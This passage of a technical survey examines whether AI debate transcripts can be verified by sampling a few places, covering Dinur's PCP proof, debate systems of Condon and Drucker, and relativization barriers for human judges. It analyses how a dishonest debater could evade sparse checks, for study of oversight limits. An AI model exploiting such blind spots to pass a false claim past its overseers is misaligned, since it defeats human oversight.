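*Powering* replaces single links by walks of t steps, where t is a fixed number. For each point, the prover now has to list the values of that point and of all points within about t/2 steps. Every walk of t steps gives a new constraint on the lists at its two ends. The lists must agree on the points they share and satisfy the old constraints on the links between those points. A long walk is more likely than a single link to run into a violation. The preprocessing is needed because a walk on the bare ring would go back and forth over the same few links. Dinur proves that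 powering multiplies a small gap by roughly √t, even if the prover gives the same point different values in different lists. If each point has d links, the number of constraints grows by a factor of dᵗ⁻¹.

*Composition* fixes a side effect of powering, which turns the value at each point into a long list. After a few rounds, the verifier would be reading enormous lists. Dinur therefore uses a small inner proof to replace each constraint on long lists with a system of constraints on three-bit values. As in the algebraic construction, the inner proof can use an inefficient encoding because it covers so little. The inner proofs must share the locations that hold the original values. Otherwise the prover could easily satisfy each constraint of the ring by using a different colouring for each one.

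Dinur chooses t large enough for the factor of √t to outweigh the losses in the other two operations. For a network G and the network G′ that comes out of one round, she gets

gap(G′) ≥ min(2 · gap(G), α) and size(G′) ≤ C · size(G),

where α and C are positive constants. If some assignment satisfies every constraint of G, some assignment also satisfies every constraint of G′, so true claims remain provable.

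After k rounds the gap is at least 2ᵏ/m, or α if that is smaller. About log₂ m rounds are therefore enough to make it constant. For the ring, 14 rounds suffice, since 2¹⁴ = 16,384. Over log₂ m rounds the size grows by a factor of

C^(log₂ m) = m^(log₂ C),

which is polynomial in m, as the PCP theorem requires. It is a large polynomial, however. If C were only 8, the final network would have a size of about m⁴, or 10¹⁶ for the ring, and the factor dᵗ⁻¹ makes the real C much larger than 8.

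Dinur obtained far shorter proofs by starting with a wider gap. Eli Ben-Sasson and Madhu Sudan had already constructed PCPs of length n times a power of log n, but their verifier read more than a constant number of bits. Dinur turned their construction into a network with a gap of one over a power of log n. The gap then needs only O(log log n) doublings, which multiply the size by only another power of log n.

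A verifier who picks one constraint and reads its two values accepts a false claim with probability at most 1 minus the gap. Repeating the check lowers this error but requires more reading. Much recent work studies how small the error can be when the verifier reads only two symbols, each possibly longer than a bit. Andrej Bogdanov proved that powering cannot bring this error below 1/2. Parallel repetition, an older method, can make the error arbitrarily small by bundling t constraints into one, but this raises the size to its t-th power. In *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX*, Bafna, Minzer and colleagues (2024) reached any constant error with two symbols and a length of n times a power of log n.

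In their construction, the power of log n rises very steeply as the permitted error shrinks. *Polynomial Swap Coboundary Expansion with Applications to LTCs and PCPs* (Dikstein, Oppenheim and Valentiner-Branth, 2026) reduces this dependence from a double exponential to a single one. It also describes a still newer construction in which the power does not depend on the error.

### Errors in the checks themselves

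The theorem assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake in a local check, which is a small calculation on a few bits. Occasional random mistakes do limited harm because more checks make up for them, but a systematic blind spot is more dangerous. Suppose a false claim makes at least a fraction γ of the checks fail, but the verifier always overlooks failures in a fraction β of all checks. A prover who knows this will try to put all the errors there, and the theorem then guarantees only that the verifier sees a fraction γ − β of the checks fail. For the proof based on the Hadamard code, γ is 1/36, or about 2.8%, so a blind spot that covers 3% of the possible checks could hide every failure.

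Damage to an honest proof is easier to deal with. As Anshu and colleagues note, PCP verification still works after someone corrupts a small constant fraction of the bits, because a verifier that reads few bits rarely reads a damaged one. In the Hadamard proof, each of the 12 bits in a round comes from a uniformly random place in its table, so if 0.1% of each table is damaged, at most 1.2% of the rounds touch a damaged bit. For a false claim, at least 2.8% of the rounds fail, so the verifier can tell the two cases apart by rejecting only when 2% or more of the rounds fail. It needs about 1,200 rounds to be right at least 95% of the time in both cases, whereas 107 would be enough if proofs were undamaged and it rejected at the first failure.

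Repetition works only if honest proofs fail clearly less often than proofs of false claims. If honest proofs also failed in 3% of the rounds, no number of repetitions would be guaranteed to separate true claims from false ones.

### The cost to an honest prover

If the encoding takes more computation than an honest prover can do, the verifier must either reject every unencoded text, and with it many true claims, or accept unencoded texts. If it accepts them, a cheating prover will also send an unencoded text, with one bad step in it.

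In theory the cost has become quite low. The table shows the length of the proof for a circuit or formula of size n.

| Construction | Length of the proof | What the verifier reads |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Sasson and colleagues | n · 2^((log n)^ε), for any fixed ε > 0 | A constant number of bits |
| Dinur | n times a power of log n | A constant number of bits |
| Bafna and colleagues | n times a power of log n that depends on the error | Two symbols |
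| Gay and Jeronimo | A constant times n log n | A constant number of bits |

Researchers have achieved proof lengths proportional to n only by letting the verifier read n^ε places in the proof or exchange messages with the prover.

These formulas are a poor guide to what anyone could use today. Gay and Jeronimo call the constants in their construction "astronomical" and have not tried to reduce them. Their prover and verifier both run in polynomial time, but the verifier must first work through the whole circuit.

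The length of the encoded proof also depends on the conditions that a solution must meet, not only on the length of the solution. A solution to a logical formula is just a list of values for its variables, so it can be short even when the formula has a great many conditions. Drucker recounts in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* that Lance Fortnow and Rahul Santhanam ruled out PCPs whose length is polynomial in the number of variables alone, unless NP is contained in a class called coNP/poly. Most complexity theorists think that containment is very unlikely.

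### Proofs that a text is nearly right

An ordinary PCP verifier reads the claim in full and saves effort only on the proof. Someone who spot-checks a long transcript wants to avoid reading the transcript as well. Ben-Sasson and colleagues defined PCPs of proximity for this situation. The verifier gets a text and an additional proof that the text is valid, and every look at either of them counts as a query. It has to meet two requirements:

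- If the text is valid, there is a proof that the verifier always accepts.
- If the text differs from every valid text in more than a fraction δ of its places, the verifier accepts with probability less than s, whatever the proof.

Nothing is required for texts that are invalid but close to a valid one.

Ben-Sasson and colleagues give an example in which the text is a table recording whether each pair of points in a network is linked. The table is valid if one can colour the points red and blue so that linked points always differ. The proof lists a colour for each point. The verifier checks random pairs and rejects if it finds a link between two points of the same colour. Suppose more than a fraction δ of the table's entries would have to change to make it valid. Then under any colouring, more than a fraction δ of the entries must be links between points of the same colour, because deleting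 those links would make the table valid. Checking about 3/δ random pairs therefore gives a 95% chance of rejection, however large the network is.

The same verifier will almost always accept the ring of 10,001 points. The ring is not two-colourable, but removing one link would make it so, and that would change only two entries in a table of about 100 million.

No verifier that reads only a few symbols of a text can reliably reject one that is almost valid. A prover can change one symbol of a valid million-symbol text so that it becomes invalid, then hand it over with the honest proof for the original. Unless the verifier reads the changed symbol, it sees what it would have seen with the valid text, which it has to accept. If it reads 20 randomly chosen places in the text, it detects the change with probability at most 1 in 50,000. For this reason, Gur, Minzer and colleagues (2025) note in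 *3-Query RLDCs are Strictly Stronger than 3-Query LDCs* that any guarantee has to depend on how far the text is from a valid one. Dinur's version, which she calls an assignment tester, rejects with probability at least proportional to that distance.

The weaker guarantee is enough to prove the PCP theorem. Suppose a prover claims that some circuit has an input for which it outputs 1. The text is the supposed input, and it is valid if the circuit outputs 1 on it. If the claim is false, there are no valid texts, so no text can be close to one, and the verifier rejects whatever the prover writes. Ben-Sasson and colleagues use this argument to turn a PCP of proximity for checking given inputs into an ordinary PCP. A small number of queries is also enough, since Gur and colleagues constructed PCPs of proximity that read three symbols and have a small error for texts far from every valid one.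 Their length is N times a power of log N for a circuit of size N.

The guarantee is restrictive when a valid text exists and the prover submits something slightly different, though for some purposes this hardly matters. In *Fast approximate PCPs*, Ergün, Kumar and Rubinfeld study cases in which the verifier only needs to check that an answer is close to correct, for example that a set of items fits into a small number of containers. Their verifier runs in time bounded by a power of the logarithm of the input's size, which is too short to read the whole list of items.

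If a small flaw matters, the text itself has to be written in an error-correcting code, as the theorems are in the work of Babai and colleagues. A contract or debate transcript in ordinary prose is not encoded this way, so deleting a single "not" can reverse its meaning and still leave it almost identical to a valid text.

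## Can a debate be judged from a few random places in its transcript?

A version of the PCP theorem holds for debates. The original theorem deals with one prover and one finished proof. A debate is harder to encode because two opponents write it in turns and at least one may want the check to give the wrong result.

*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) introduces the question with a voter who is too busy to catch more than a few bits of a debate between two candidates. From a few random sound bites, the voter can "with near certainty figure out who won", provided the candidates choose the right debate format, which looks nothing like a debate between politicians.

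Their theorem, which they first presented in 1993, is

PSPACE = PCD(log n, 1).

PCD stands for probabilistically checkable debate. Player 1 argues that a claim is true and player 0 argues that it is false, so each number is the verdict that player wants. They take turns writing, and each sees everything written so far. When they have finished, the verifier tosses at most a constant times log n coins. The claim and the coins determine a constant number of places in the transcript. The verifier reads the bits there and names a winner. (A query is again one look at one bit.) Two conditions must hold:

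- If the claim is true, player 1 has a strategy that always wins, whatever player 0 writes and however the coins fall.
- If the claim is false, player 0 has a strategy that keeps player 1's chance of winning to at most 1/2, whatever player 1 writes.

In a PCP, the verifier will probably reject any purported proof of a false claim. In a debate, a false claim may pass unless player 0 contests it well. Chen and colleagues object to this dependence, since debate assumes two equally able AI models, one of them truthful.

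The verifier loses nothing by reading so little. As Drucker recounts, Ashok Chandra and Larry Stockmeyer had shown in 1976 that a judge who reads the whole debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. Random reading cannot settle more than that either, because a computer with polynomial memory can play through all possible debates one at a time and try every outcome of the coins for each. The coins are essential, however. Without them, a verifier that reads a constant number of bits can settle only problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time with no debate at all. (A judge without coins needs about log n queries, by a method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues that requires no encoding.)

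### Why a proof at the end is not enough

If the players debate as usual and player 1 then adds a PCP showing that an ordinary judge would have accepted the transcript, a verifier that checks only a few random places can still be fooled. Suppose the debate consists of 10,000 one-bit moves, and player 1 wins only if player 0's first move repeats player 1's. Player 0 writes the opposite bit. Player 1 can then change that bit in a private copy of the transcript and write a flawless proof about the copy. A verifier that compares the copy with the original in 20 random places will notice the change on average once in 500 attempts.

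Encoding each move separately does not solve this, because a move still takes up only one ten-thousandth of the transcript. Condon and colleagues therefore first find a format in which the verifier needs to read only a few whole rounds, then reduce what it must read from those rounds to a few bits.

### From a whole debate to four rounds

The first step uses a game that can express any problem in PSPACE. The players take turns setting variables to 0 or 1, and player 1 wins if the final values make a given formula true. For example, the formula might be "x₁ or x₂ is 1, and x₃ differs from x₂", where player 1 sets x₁ and x₃ and player 0 sets x₂. Player 1 can always win by setting x₁ to 1 and x₃ to the opposite of x₂.

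In an ordinary debate the players would write three bits. In the new format, each round contains the player's answers to every line of play that the opponent has raised so far:

| Round | Player | Lines of play (x₁, x₂, x₃) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0 |

In round 4, player 0 takes back its earlier move. Player 1 answers the new move and keeps its old answer. In a single round, a player may list several of its opponent's moves from the same position, but only one of its own. Player 0 therefore can't list both values of x₂, so comparing its second-round text with its later text shows that it changed its move.

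The debate has many more rounds than there are variables. At the end, the verifier reads each player's last round. If both players follow the rules, they have exactly one line of play in common. If that line sets all the variables, the verifier evaluates the formula and is done.

If the line is incomplete, one of the players has been stalling. The verifier then picks a random earlier round by player 1 and reads it and the round before it. It checks whether either text breaks the rules or contradicts the same player's last round, and whether player 1 took up player 0's latest answer. Player 1 loses the debate if the verifier finds a fault by player 1 and wins otherwise, so an honest player 1 never loses at this step.

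A stalling player 1 can pass this test only a few times. Condon and colleagues prove that whenever it passes, the line of play that the last two rounds share has grown longer than in any of its earlier rounds. With n variables this can happen at most n − 1 times, because at length n the formula decides. If there are g rounds, the verifier chooses among (g − 3)/2 of them, so player 1 gets away with a false claim with probability at most

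2(n − 1)/(g − 3).

For 100 variables and 4,001 rounds, this is 198/3,998, or about 5%.

The verifier reads at most four rounds, but these rounds can be very long. A late round may list as many lines of play as there have been rounds.

### From four rounds to a few bits

Now that only a few rounds matter, encoding each one helps. Condon and colleagues combine the two codes used in the PCP theorem. They write a move as a table of values of a low-degree polynomial, then replace each value with its table of sums.

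Before replying, a player decodes the opponent's move to the nearest codeword, which is the correctly encoded move that differs from it in the fewest places. The player then looks up the right reply in the original debate and encodes it. A few errors in a move therefore don't affect the debate.

The difficult case is an opponent who deliberately encodes badly. When the claim is true, player 0 will lose anyway, so it has no reason to encode correctly. For example, the tables of sums for 101 and 100 are 01011010 and 00001111. Player 0 could write 00001010, which differs from each table in two places. Player 1 would have to guess which one was meant, and player 0 could later insist on the other.

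Smaller amounts of damage cause a different problem. Suppose player 0 flips 2% of the bits in an otherwise correct move. A few random checks will usually miss the flipped bits, but sometimes the verifier will read one, find that it conflicts with player 1's proof, and blame player 1. A true claim can then lose, which the definition never allows.

Condon and colleagues solve both problems by giving player 1 one more round at the end. In it, player 1 writes:

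- a new encoding of each string that player 0 wrote, including any errors in it;
- for every bit of those strings, a short PCP that the new encoding agrees with what player 0 wrote;
- for every possible outcome of the four-round verifier's coins, a PCP that this verifier would have decided for player 1, or that one of the moves it read from player 0 was badly encoded.

The four-round verifier tosses few coins, so the list of outcomes is not too long, with about a million entries for 20 coins. The new verifier picks one outcome at random and checks that outcome's PCP in a few places. For each of player 0's moves involved, it also checks that a random bit of the original move agrees with player 1's new encoding of it.

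Player 1 must be able to prove an accusation of bad encoding. For an arbitrary code, showing that a string is far from every codeword could require checking all the codewords. The code used here has a fast decoder that finds the right codeword whenever at most 1/12 of the places are wrong. Player 1 can therefore test a string by decoding it, re-encoding the result and comparing that with the original string. If the two differ in more than 1/12 of the places, no codeword is within that distance of the original. This test takes polynomial time, so player 1 can write a PCP of its result.

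A dishonest player 1 might try to misquote an honest player 0 in the new encoding. If it changes more than 1/12 of a move, the verifier's random bit lands on a change at least that often, and the short PCP for that bit then fails at least half the time. If it changes less, the misquoted string still decodes to the move that player 0 made and does not count as badly encoded. Player 1 then gains nothing from the change and has to prove something false. If the four-round verifier would decide for player 0 on at least half of its coin outcomes, the new verifier catches a false claim with probability at least

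1/2 · 1/12 · 1/2 = 1/48.

Repeating the check 33 times with fresh coins reduces the soundness error to below 1/2.

The result also creates a gap between true and false claims, because player 0 can make at least half of the verifier's possible checks fail when the claim is false. Condon and colleagues used this gap to show that for some games, even estimating how well a player can do is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

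A skilled opponent is not always necessary. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues proved in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions* that the verifier can still settle every problem in PSPACE with a constant number of queries if player 0 writes only random bits. In this different format, player 1 in effect answers random questions. But Chen and colleagues point out that earlier results about proofs with a single prover do not immediately carry over to computations that consult human judgment.

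### Drucker's stable debates

The 1995 format produces very long debates because the players keep repeating earlier moves. Drucker estimates that this at least cubes the size of the problem. In 2011 he found a way to keep the debate's total length to s times a power of log s, where s is the size of the original judge's circuit. For a judge with 10,000 gates, cubic growth gives about 10¹² bits, while Drucker's bound gives 10,000 times a power of log s, which is about 13.

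The construction first makes the debate stable. In a stable debate, if the claim is false, player 0 can force a transcript that differs in a constant fraction of places from every transcript the judge would accept. The debate with 10,000 one-bit moves is not stable, because changing one bit turns player 0's win into a loss.

Once a debate is stable, the final step is for player 1 to add a PCP of proximity. Such proofs protect only against transcripts that are far from every accepted one, which is enough because player 0 can keep the transcript that far away in a stable debate.

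To make the debate stable, Drucker borrows from research on conversations over noisy lines. An ordinary error-correcting code can only encode a complete message, but debaters have to reply move by move. Leonard Schulman had shown how to rewrite any two-person conversation so that it reaches the right result even if an adversary corrupts one in 240 of the transmitted bits. The rewritten conversation is only a constant factor longer. Mark Braverman and Anup Rao later raised the tolerable share of errors to almost a quarter, using symbols from a larger but fixed alphabet.

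In these methods, each symbol depends on everything the sender has said so far. If the sender's messages are the numbers u₁, u₂, and so on, the k-th symbol is, in slightly simplified form,

u₁rₖ + u₂rₖ₋₁ + ··· + uₖr₁ (mod p),

where p is a prime and r₁, r₂, … is a fixed list of numbers. Suppose two histories differ only in the first message, by an amount d. Their k-th symbols then differ by d · rₖ, so the difference reappears wherever rₖ is not zero. With a well-chosen list, two histories that separated k symbols ago differ in at least 7/8 of the last k symbols. This is called a tree code.

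Drucker uses "noise" to mean any changes that player 1 makes to the transcript before writing a proof about it, since nothing in a debate gets lost in transmission. Suppose player 0 has a winning strategy and follows the coding method. Then player 1 can turn a loss into a win only by changing about an eighth or more of the symbols, or by producing a transcript in which player 1 visibly breaks the method's rules.

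The players therefore also need a way to settle whether player 1 followed those rules. The full debate goes like this:

1. Player 1 proposes the list r₁, r₂, … for the tree code.
2. The players hold the original debate in coded form, and player 1 states its outcome.
3. Player 1 writes an encoded copy of this coded debate.
4. The players hold a short side debate about whether the list is good, whether player 1 followed the code, and whether the stated outcome is right.
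5. Player 1 adds the PCP of proximity.

The side debate is necessary because nobody knew a fast way to decode a tree code when an adversary chooses the errors. The players have unlimited computing power in this model, so they do the decoding for the judge. If player 1 claims that a message is the nearest match to a damaged string, player 0 can refute the claim by naming a nearer one, and the judge only has to compare two distances. Similarly, player 0 can show that the list in step 1 is bad by naming two histories whose symbols are too similar.

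Drucker keeps the side debate to a fixed number of turns, so each turn can take up a constant fraction of the transcript and an ordinary error-correcting code is enough to protect it. Bad encoding is also much easier to handle, because the judge of the stable debate reads everything. It can measure how far each move in the side debate is from a codeword and rule against the first player whose move is too far from one. Only the verifier that later checks the PCP of proximity reads at random.

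Nobody checks whether player 0 follows the tree code. If it does not, the coded debate may end before reaching a complete outcome, in which case the judge decides for player 1. Player 0 therefore has a good reason to follow the code, and an honest player 1 cannot lose because player 0 misbehaves.

The number of checks does not increase with the length of the debate, but it is large. The difference that Drucker's argument guarantees covers less than one in 200 places. By this bound, a verifier would need at least several hundred checks to have a 95% chance of catching a false claim.

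Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, constructs for every problem in P a debate whose verifier has only a fixed amount of memory. The verifier reads the debate in order and secretly checks one randomly chosen part of a simulated computation.

### Formal questions and unreadable bits

These theorems justify judging a debate from a random sample if the question is formally specified, the judge's rule is a known program, and the players write in the required encoding. Few AI debates would meet those conditions, and even when they are met, the practical benefit is smaller than the story of the busy voter suggests.

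A bit in the encoded debate of Condon and colleagues records whether certain binary digits of one value of a polynomial have an even or odd sum. Unlike a voter hearing a sound bite, someone who read a hundred of these bits would learn nothing about the arguments. A computer has to choose which bits to read and evaluate them, so the check doesn't use a human judge's understanding.

A computer doesn't save much work either. In Drucker's description, the verifier first turns the claim into a list of constraints, and the bound on the list's length is slightly larger than the size of the original judge's circuit. Running the original judge on the whole transcript could well be faster. Reading bits is seldom most of the work for an overseer with a fast computer, but the number of bits read matters a great deal in proofs that problems are hard to approximate, which is what Condon and colleagues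 and Drucker wanted the theorems for.

Reading random passages would save a human judge far more effort if it worked on ordinary transcripts, but these are generally not stable. In an example from Li and colleagues, a debater claims that 50 of 99 papers support a conclusion, so a single misreported paper is enough to reverse the majority. A judge who reads a few random passages may easily miss that paper.

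The debaters could write in plain English and have software encode their words. The encoding would protect the text against small alterations, but player 1 would still have to prove that the judge would have accepted the text. That proof requires the judge's rule as a circuit or a program, which a human judge cannot supply.

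## Why does the encoding fail when the steps rest on human judgment?

The encodings behind the PCP theorem turn the rule for each step into algebra, which is easy for a logical gate. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas agree with logic on 0 and 1, but they also have values at every other number in the field. Modulo 11, for example, "5 and 7" is 35, which reduces to 2. This has no logical meaning, but the verifier needs such values because it checks the equations at random points, whose coordinates can be any numbers in the field and are hardly ever all zeros and ones.

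A person can only answer questions that mean something. Suppose a lawyer judges clauses by two features. Let a be 1 if the clause makes the seller the buyer's only supplier, and let b be 1 if the buyer can cancel. She rejects a clause only if a = 1 and b = 0. Write h(a, b) for her verdict, with 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". The simplest polynomial that agrees with her four verdicts is

h(0,0)(1 − a)(1 − b) + h(0,1)(1 − a)b + h(1,0)a(1 − b) + h(1,1)ab.

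At the point a = 5, b = 7, again modulo 11, its value is 9. Nobody can get this number by asking the lawyer, since no clause has a 5 for exclusivity and a 7 for cancellation. The verifier could compute it from her four verdicts, but it would need all of them, because their weights at this point are 2, 5, 3 and 2, and changing any one verdict changes the result. If a question takes 100 bits to write down, a single value can depend on 2¹⁰⁰ verdicts, or about 10³⁰.

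A verifier that knows the lawyer's rule has a much easier task, because it can write the rule as 1 − a(1 − b), substitute a = 5 and b = 7, and get 31 without asking her anything.

The prover could supply the value, but it might have changed one verdict before computing that value, and the verifier has no efficient way to detect the change. Asking the lawyer to guess an answer for (5, 7) wouldn't help either, because her guesses at different points need not fit a single polynomial.

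### What it means for a result to relativize

To test whether a result depends on examining how a rule works internally, complexity theorists give every party the same oracle and check whether the result still holds. If it holds for every possible oracle, the result relativizes.

Most results in complexity theory pass this test. The main exceptions came from research on interactive proofs, and Fortnow describes one from his own work in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*. In 1986 he and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle relative to which some problem in co-NP has no interactive proof. (A problem is in co-NP if a verifier can efficiently check a written proof of every "no" answer.) They conjectured that the same was true without an oracle. Three years later, Fortnow and three other researchers proved the opposite, that every problem in co-NP has an interactive proof. Others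 soon extended this to every problem in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE.

The 1986 oracle was still valid, so the new proof had to use something that stops working when an oracle is present. Fortnow argues that this is the algebra. To support this, he shows that IP = PSPACE still holds if the oracle also answers questions about a polynomial that extends it, so that the verifier can ask about points like (5, 7). *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1994) proved that the result fails with a random oracle, which decides each answer by a coin toss.

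Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have turned the test into a rule of thumb, the relativization heuristic. Under this heuristic, a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, because the verifiers in AI safety are people, whose judgment behaves like an oracle. The PCP theorem and IP = PSPACE fail this test, but the basic theorem about debate between two competing provers passes because the judge can consult an oracle while reading the end of the debate.

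The institute's researchers have not defined exactly what counts as a nonrelativizing result, and they would welcome an application that violates the heuristic, since nonrelativizing methods are often more powerful. They also limit the heuristic to messy settings in which a human, or something like one, does the verifying. Even there, it is not enough for a result to relativize, because an oracle that everyone can consult models the limits of human judgment but not the limits of what the AI systems themselves can work out.

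Some results about proofs with many provers do relativize. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows that, relative to every classical oracle, provers who cannot talk to each other can convince an ordinary verifier of the result of any efficient quantum computation. However, the construction uses an exponentially long proof, so it isn't practical.

### Two judges who differ on one question

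A few questions are not enough, and the reason has little to do with polynomials. Suppose an evaluation consists of t yes-or-no judgments by one person, and its result is whether the number of "yes" answers is even or odd. This rule is artificial, but it means that changing any one judgment changes the result. The prover claims that the number is even and writes a proof in any encoding. The verifier may read the whole proof and use unlimited computation, but it can ask the person for at most q of the t judgments.

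Suppose first that the claim is true and that the verifier accepts the honest proof with probability at least c. For each question i, let pᵢ be the probability that the verifier asks it while checking this proof. Since the verifier asks at most q questions, these probabilities sum to at most q, so at least one is no larger than q/t.

Now take the question with that small probability and imagine a second person who answers it differently but agrees with the first on everything else. For this person the number of "yes" answers is odd, so the claim is false. A cheating prover can still hand over the proof that was honest for the first person. Unless the verifier happens to ask the one question on which the two people differ, it sees exactly what it saw before. It therefore accepts the false claim with probability at least c − q/t. If the soundness error is to be at most s, then

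c − q/t ≤ s, or equivalently q ≥ (c − s)t.

With 10,000 judgments, a verifier that always accepts true claims and has a soundness error of 5% must be able to ask the person 9,500 questions, whatever the encoding. Finding one bad step in an ordinary transcript with 95% probability takes the same number of random checks. A simple procedure also meets this limit. The prover lists all 10,000 answers, and the verifier checks 9,500 of them with the person and counts the "yes" answers itself.

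The cheating prover's proof is internally consistent but does not match the person's answers. An encoding cannot spread this error because those answers are not encoded.

The same bound holds for the much more natural rule that a contract is safe only if all of its 10,000 clauses are acceptable. A lawyer who accepts every clause and one who rejects a single clause give opposite verdicts on the contract, and a verifier that asks few questions will rarely tell them apart. Showing that a contract is unsafe is much easier, because the prover can point to the bad clause and the verifier needs only one question. Under the even-or-odd rule, both verdicts take the same number of questions to check.

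Letting the verifier and the prover exchange messages doesn't change the bound. A cheating prover can respond to each message as an honest prover would if the person had given the other answer to that one question. This takes no more computing power than the honest prover needs, so limiting the prover's computing power doesn't help either.

### What the general theorems rule out

Researchers have proved limits on how much effort a verifier can save by reading less of the proof, spending less time, or asking the oracle fewer questions.

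Fortnow dealt with the reading. He constructed an oracle A such that, for every fixed k,

NP^A ⊄ PCP^A(poly(n), n^k).

Here the verifier can toss any polynomial number of coins and question A, but it reads at most about n^k bits of the proof. The case k = 1, with a human judge in the role of A, shows the problem behind the theorem. The prover claims that there is a text of n² bits that the judge would approve. An ordinary verifier reads the whole text and submits it to the judge. A verifier that reads only n bits of the proof can see only 2ⁿ different values once its coins are fixed, and each value leads to a limited number of questions. For n = 20 there are about a million values, but 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible texts. So there must be a text that the verifier is very unlikely to ask about, whatever the proof. If the judge approves only that text, the claim is true, but the verifier can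 hardly tell this judge from one who approves nothing.

This result assumes that the verifier has to write out each question for the oracle. Fortnow also considered letting the verifier use pointers to mark the beginning and end of a passage in the proof, which the oracle then judges. In *On the Relativization of Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, Jutla, Patthak and Rudra found that when questions are written out, the gap amplification step of the PCP theorem relativizes even though the whole theorem does not. With pointers, the whole theorem can be made to relativize, but if the pointers are further restricted, even gap amplification does not. They consider the restricted pointers the right model. If the oracle is a person, pointing to a long passage saves the verifier some reading, but the person still has to read the passage.

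Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, proved the limit on time. Let R be a random oracle, and let DTIME(t) stand for the problems that a program can solve in about t steps. They showed that

DTIME(t)^R ⊄ PCP(o(t), o(t))^R.

The first number in brackets is the verifier's running time, and the second is the number of proof bits it reads. o(t) means any amount that grows more slowly than t, such as the square root of t. So some t-step computations that consult R have no PCP verifier that runs in o(t) time. A verifier can always run the whole computation itself in about t steps without a proof, and the theorem shows that in general it cannot do substantially better. Without an oracle, verification can be much faster, because the time it takes depends only on the length of the input and on log t, which is about 40 when t is a trillion.

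The computation in their proof is a chain of strings, in which the oracle's answers to n questions about one string make up the next. The claim states which string comes last. Changing the answers at one link can change the rest of the chain. Their verifier must accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3, so it has to look at each link with probability at least 1/3. This agrees with the bound (c − s)t for separate judgments. Many evaluations are also chains, because a judge's answer at one step determines the next question.

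For problems where the prover has to supply a solution, written NTIME(t), Chiesa and Liu proved

NTIME(t)^R ⊄ PCP(poly(t), o(t))^R.

Even a verifier that can run for much longer than t steps cannot check the proof by reading only o(t) bits of it. Both results hold for almost every random oracle. They also extend to exchanges with many rounds, because one can write out the prover's replies to all possible messages as a single enormous proof.

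For human oversight, the most important limit is the number of questions to the oracle, because expert time costs much more than computer time. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved that some t-step computations that query a random oracle cannot be verified with o(t) questions to it, even if the proof length and the verifier's running time are both polynomial in t. The result also holds if the prover and verifier exchange messages, and if soundness is guaranteed only against provers with limited computing power. Relaxing soundness in this way usually helps a great deal in cryptography. When the computation makes no oracle queries, it allows very short proofs that a verifier can check in time polynomial in log t.

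Barbara and her co-authors had to overcome a difficulty that does not arise for a single pair of judges. Cryptographers define soundness as an average over all random oracles, so a proof system may fail completely for a few of them and still be sound. To break soundness, a cheating prover must therefore succeed for typical oracles. The cheating prover they construct runs the honest prover's program but reverses one of the oracle's answers, chosen so that the claim is true for the altered oracle. Because this pairs each oracle for which the claim is true with one for which it is false, the cheating prover succeeds often enough to break soundness.

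Short proofs exist for some other kinds of oracle. In one model, a random oracle comes with a signature scheme, so a prover can show which answers the oracle gave. A firm could have its lawyer sign each of her verdicts, then have a computer prove that 10,000 signed verdicts lead to the stated conclusion. This would help if many people needed to check the conclusion later, but the lawyer would first have to give all 10,000 verdicts. An AI debater that only predicts her verdicts couldn't use this method, because it would have no signatures.

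Cryptographers who run into this barrier usually replace the random oracle with an actual hash function and include its circuit in the proof. They have even designed components to be easy to prove things about, such as Jubjub, an elliptic curve used in the cryptocurrency Zcash. Chiesa and Liu see their results as strong evidence that such efforts are necessary. When a step rests on a lawyer's judgment, however, the lawyer can't be redesigned to make that judgment easier to prove things about.

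### Does the structure of human judgment help?

Human judgment is not a random function. A lawyer who rejects one clause will usually reject a similar clause for the same reason. Fortnow warned against treating results about random oracles as evidence about computation without oracles, since a random oracle contains much information that a specially designed problem can exploit. Chiesa and Liu suggest that an oracle is hard because the verifier cannot learn it. If the verifier could learn how the oracle works from a few questions, it could replace the oracle with a program and use the ordinary PCP theorem. The lawyer's rule in the two-feature example is easy to learn, because four verdicts are enough to determine all of it.

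But the argument about two judges only assumes that two possible judges could differ on a single question, not that their answers are random. Suppose everyone has a program that predicts a lawyer's verdicts, and everyone knows it is wrong about at most one of the 10,000 clauses in a contract. If it predicts that all the clauses are acceptable, a verifier still has to look for the one possible exception to certify the contract. The bound is again 9,500 questions.

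Structure reduces the number of questions if it rules out isolated exceptions. Suppose the clauses come in groups of ten and the lawyer always gives the same verdict on every clause in a group. Any two possible lawyers who differ must then differ on at least one whole group. There are 1,000 groups, so 950 questions are enough.

Some kinds of structure in an oracle don't let a verifier read less of the proof. Chiesa and Liu study an oracle that performs addition in a mathematical group whose elements have random names. Its answers obey laws such as a + b = b + a, but for some problems the verifier still cannot check the proof by reading only o(t) of its bits. They prove the same for random polynomials of low degree. The result also holds for oracles that are only close to random, up to a statistical distance of 1/(3e), or about 0.12.

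These results are weaker evidence about human labour than they may seem. They set a minimum on how much of the proof a verifier must read, but let it ask the oracle any polynomial number of questions. The argument about two judges doesn't carry over to low-degree polynomials, since two different low-degree polynomials disagree at many points. Barbara and colleagues note that such oracles have short proofs that are sound against provers with limited computing power. Sampling can also work when a few wrong answers would not change a computation's output.

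The structure of human judgment therefore helps less the more often one detail changes a verdict while everything around it stays the same. In a contract, a single comma can change the verdict. A verifier may be able to explain nearly all of a lawyer's verdicts from her general principles and still not know where the exception is.

### Replacing the person with a known model

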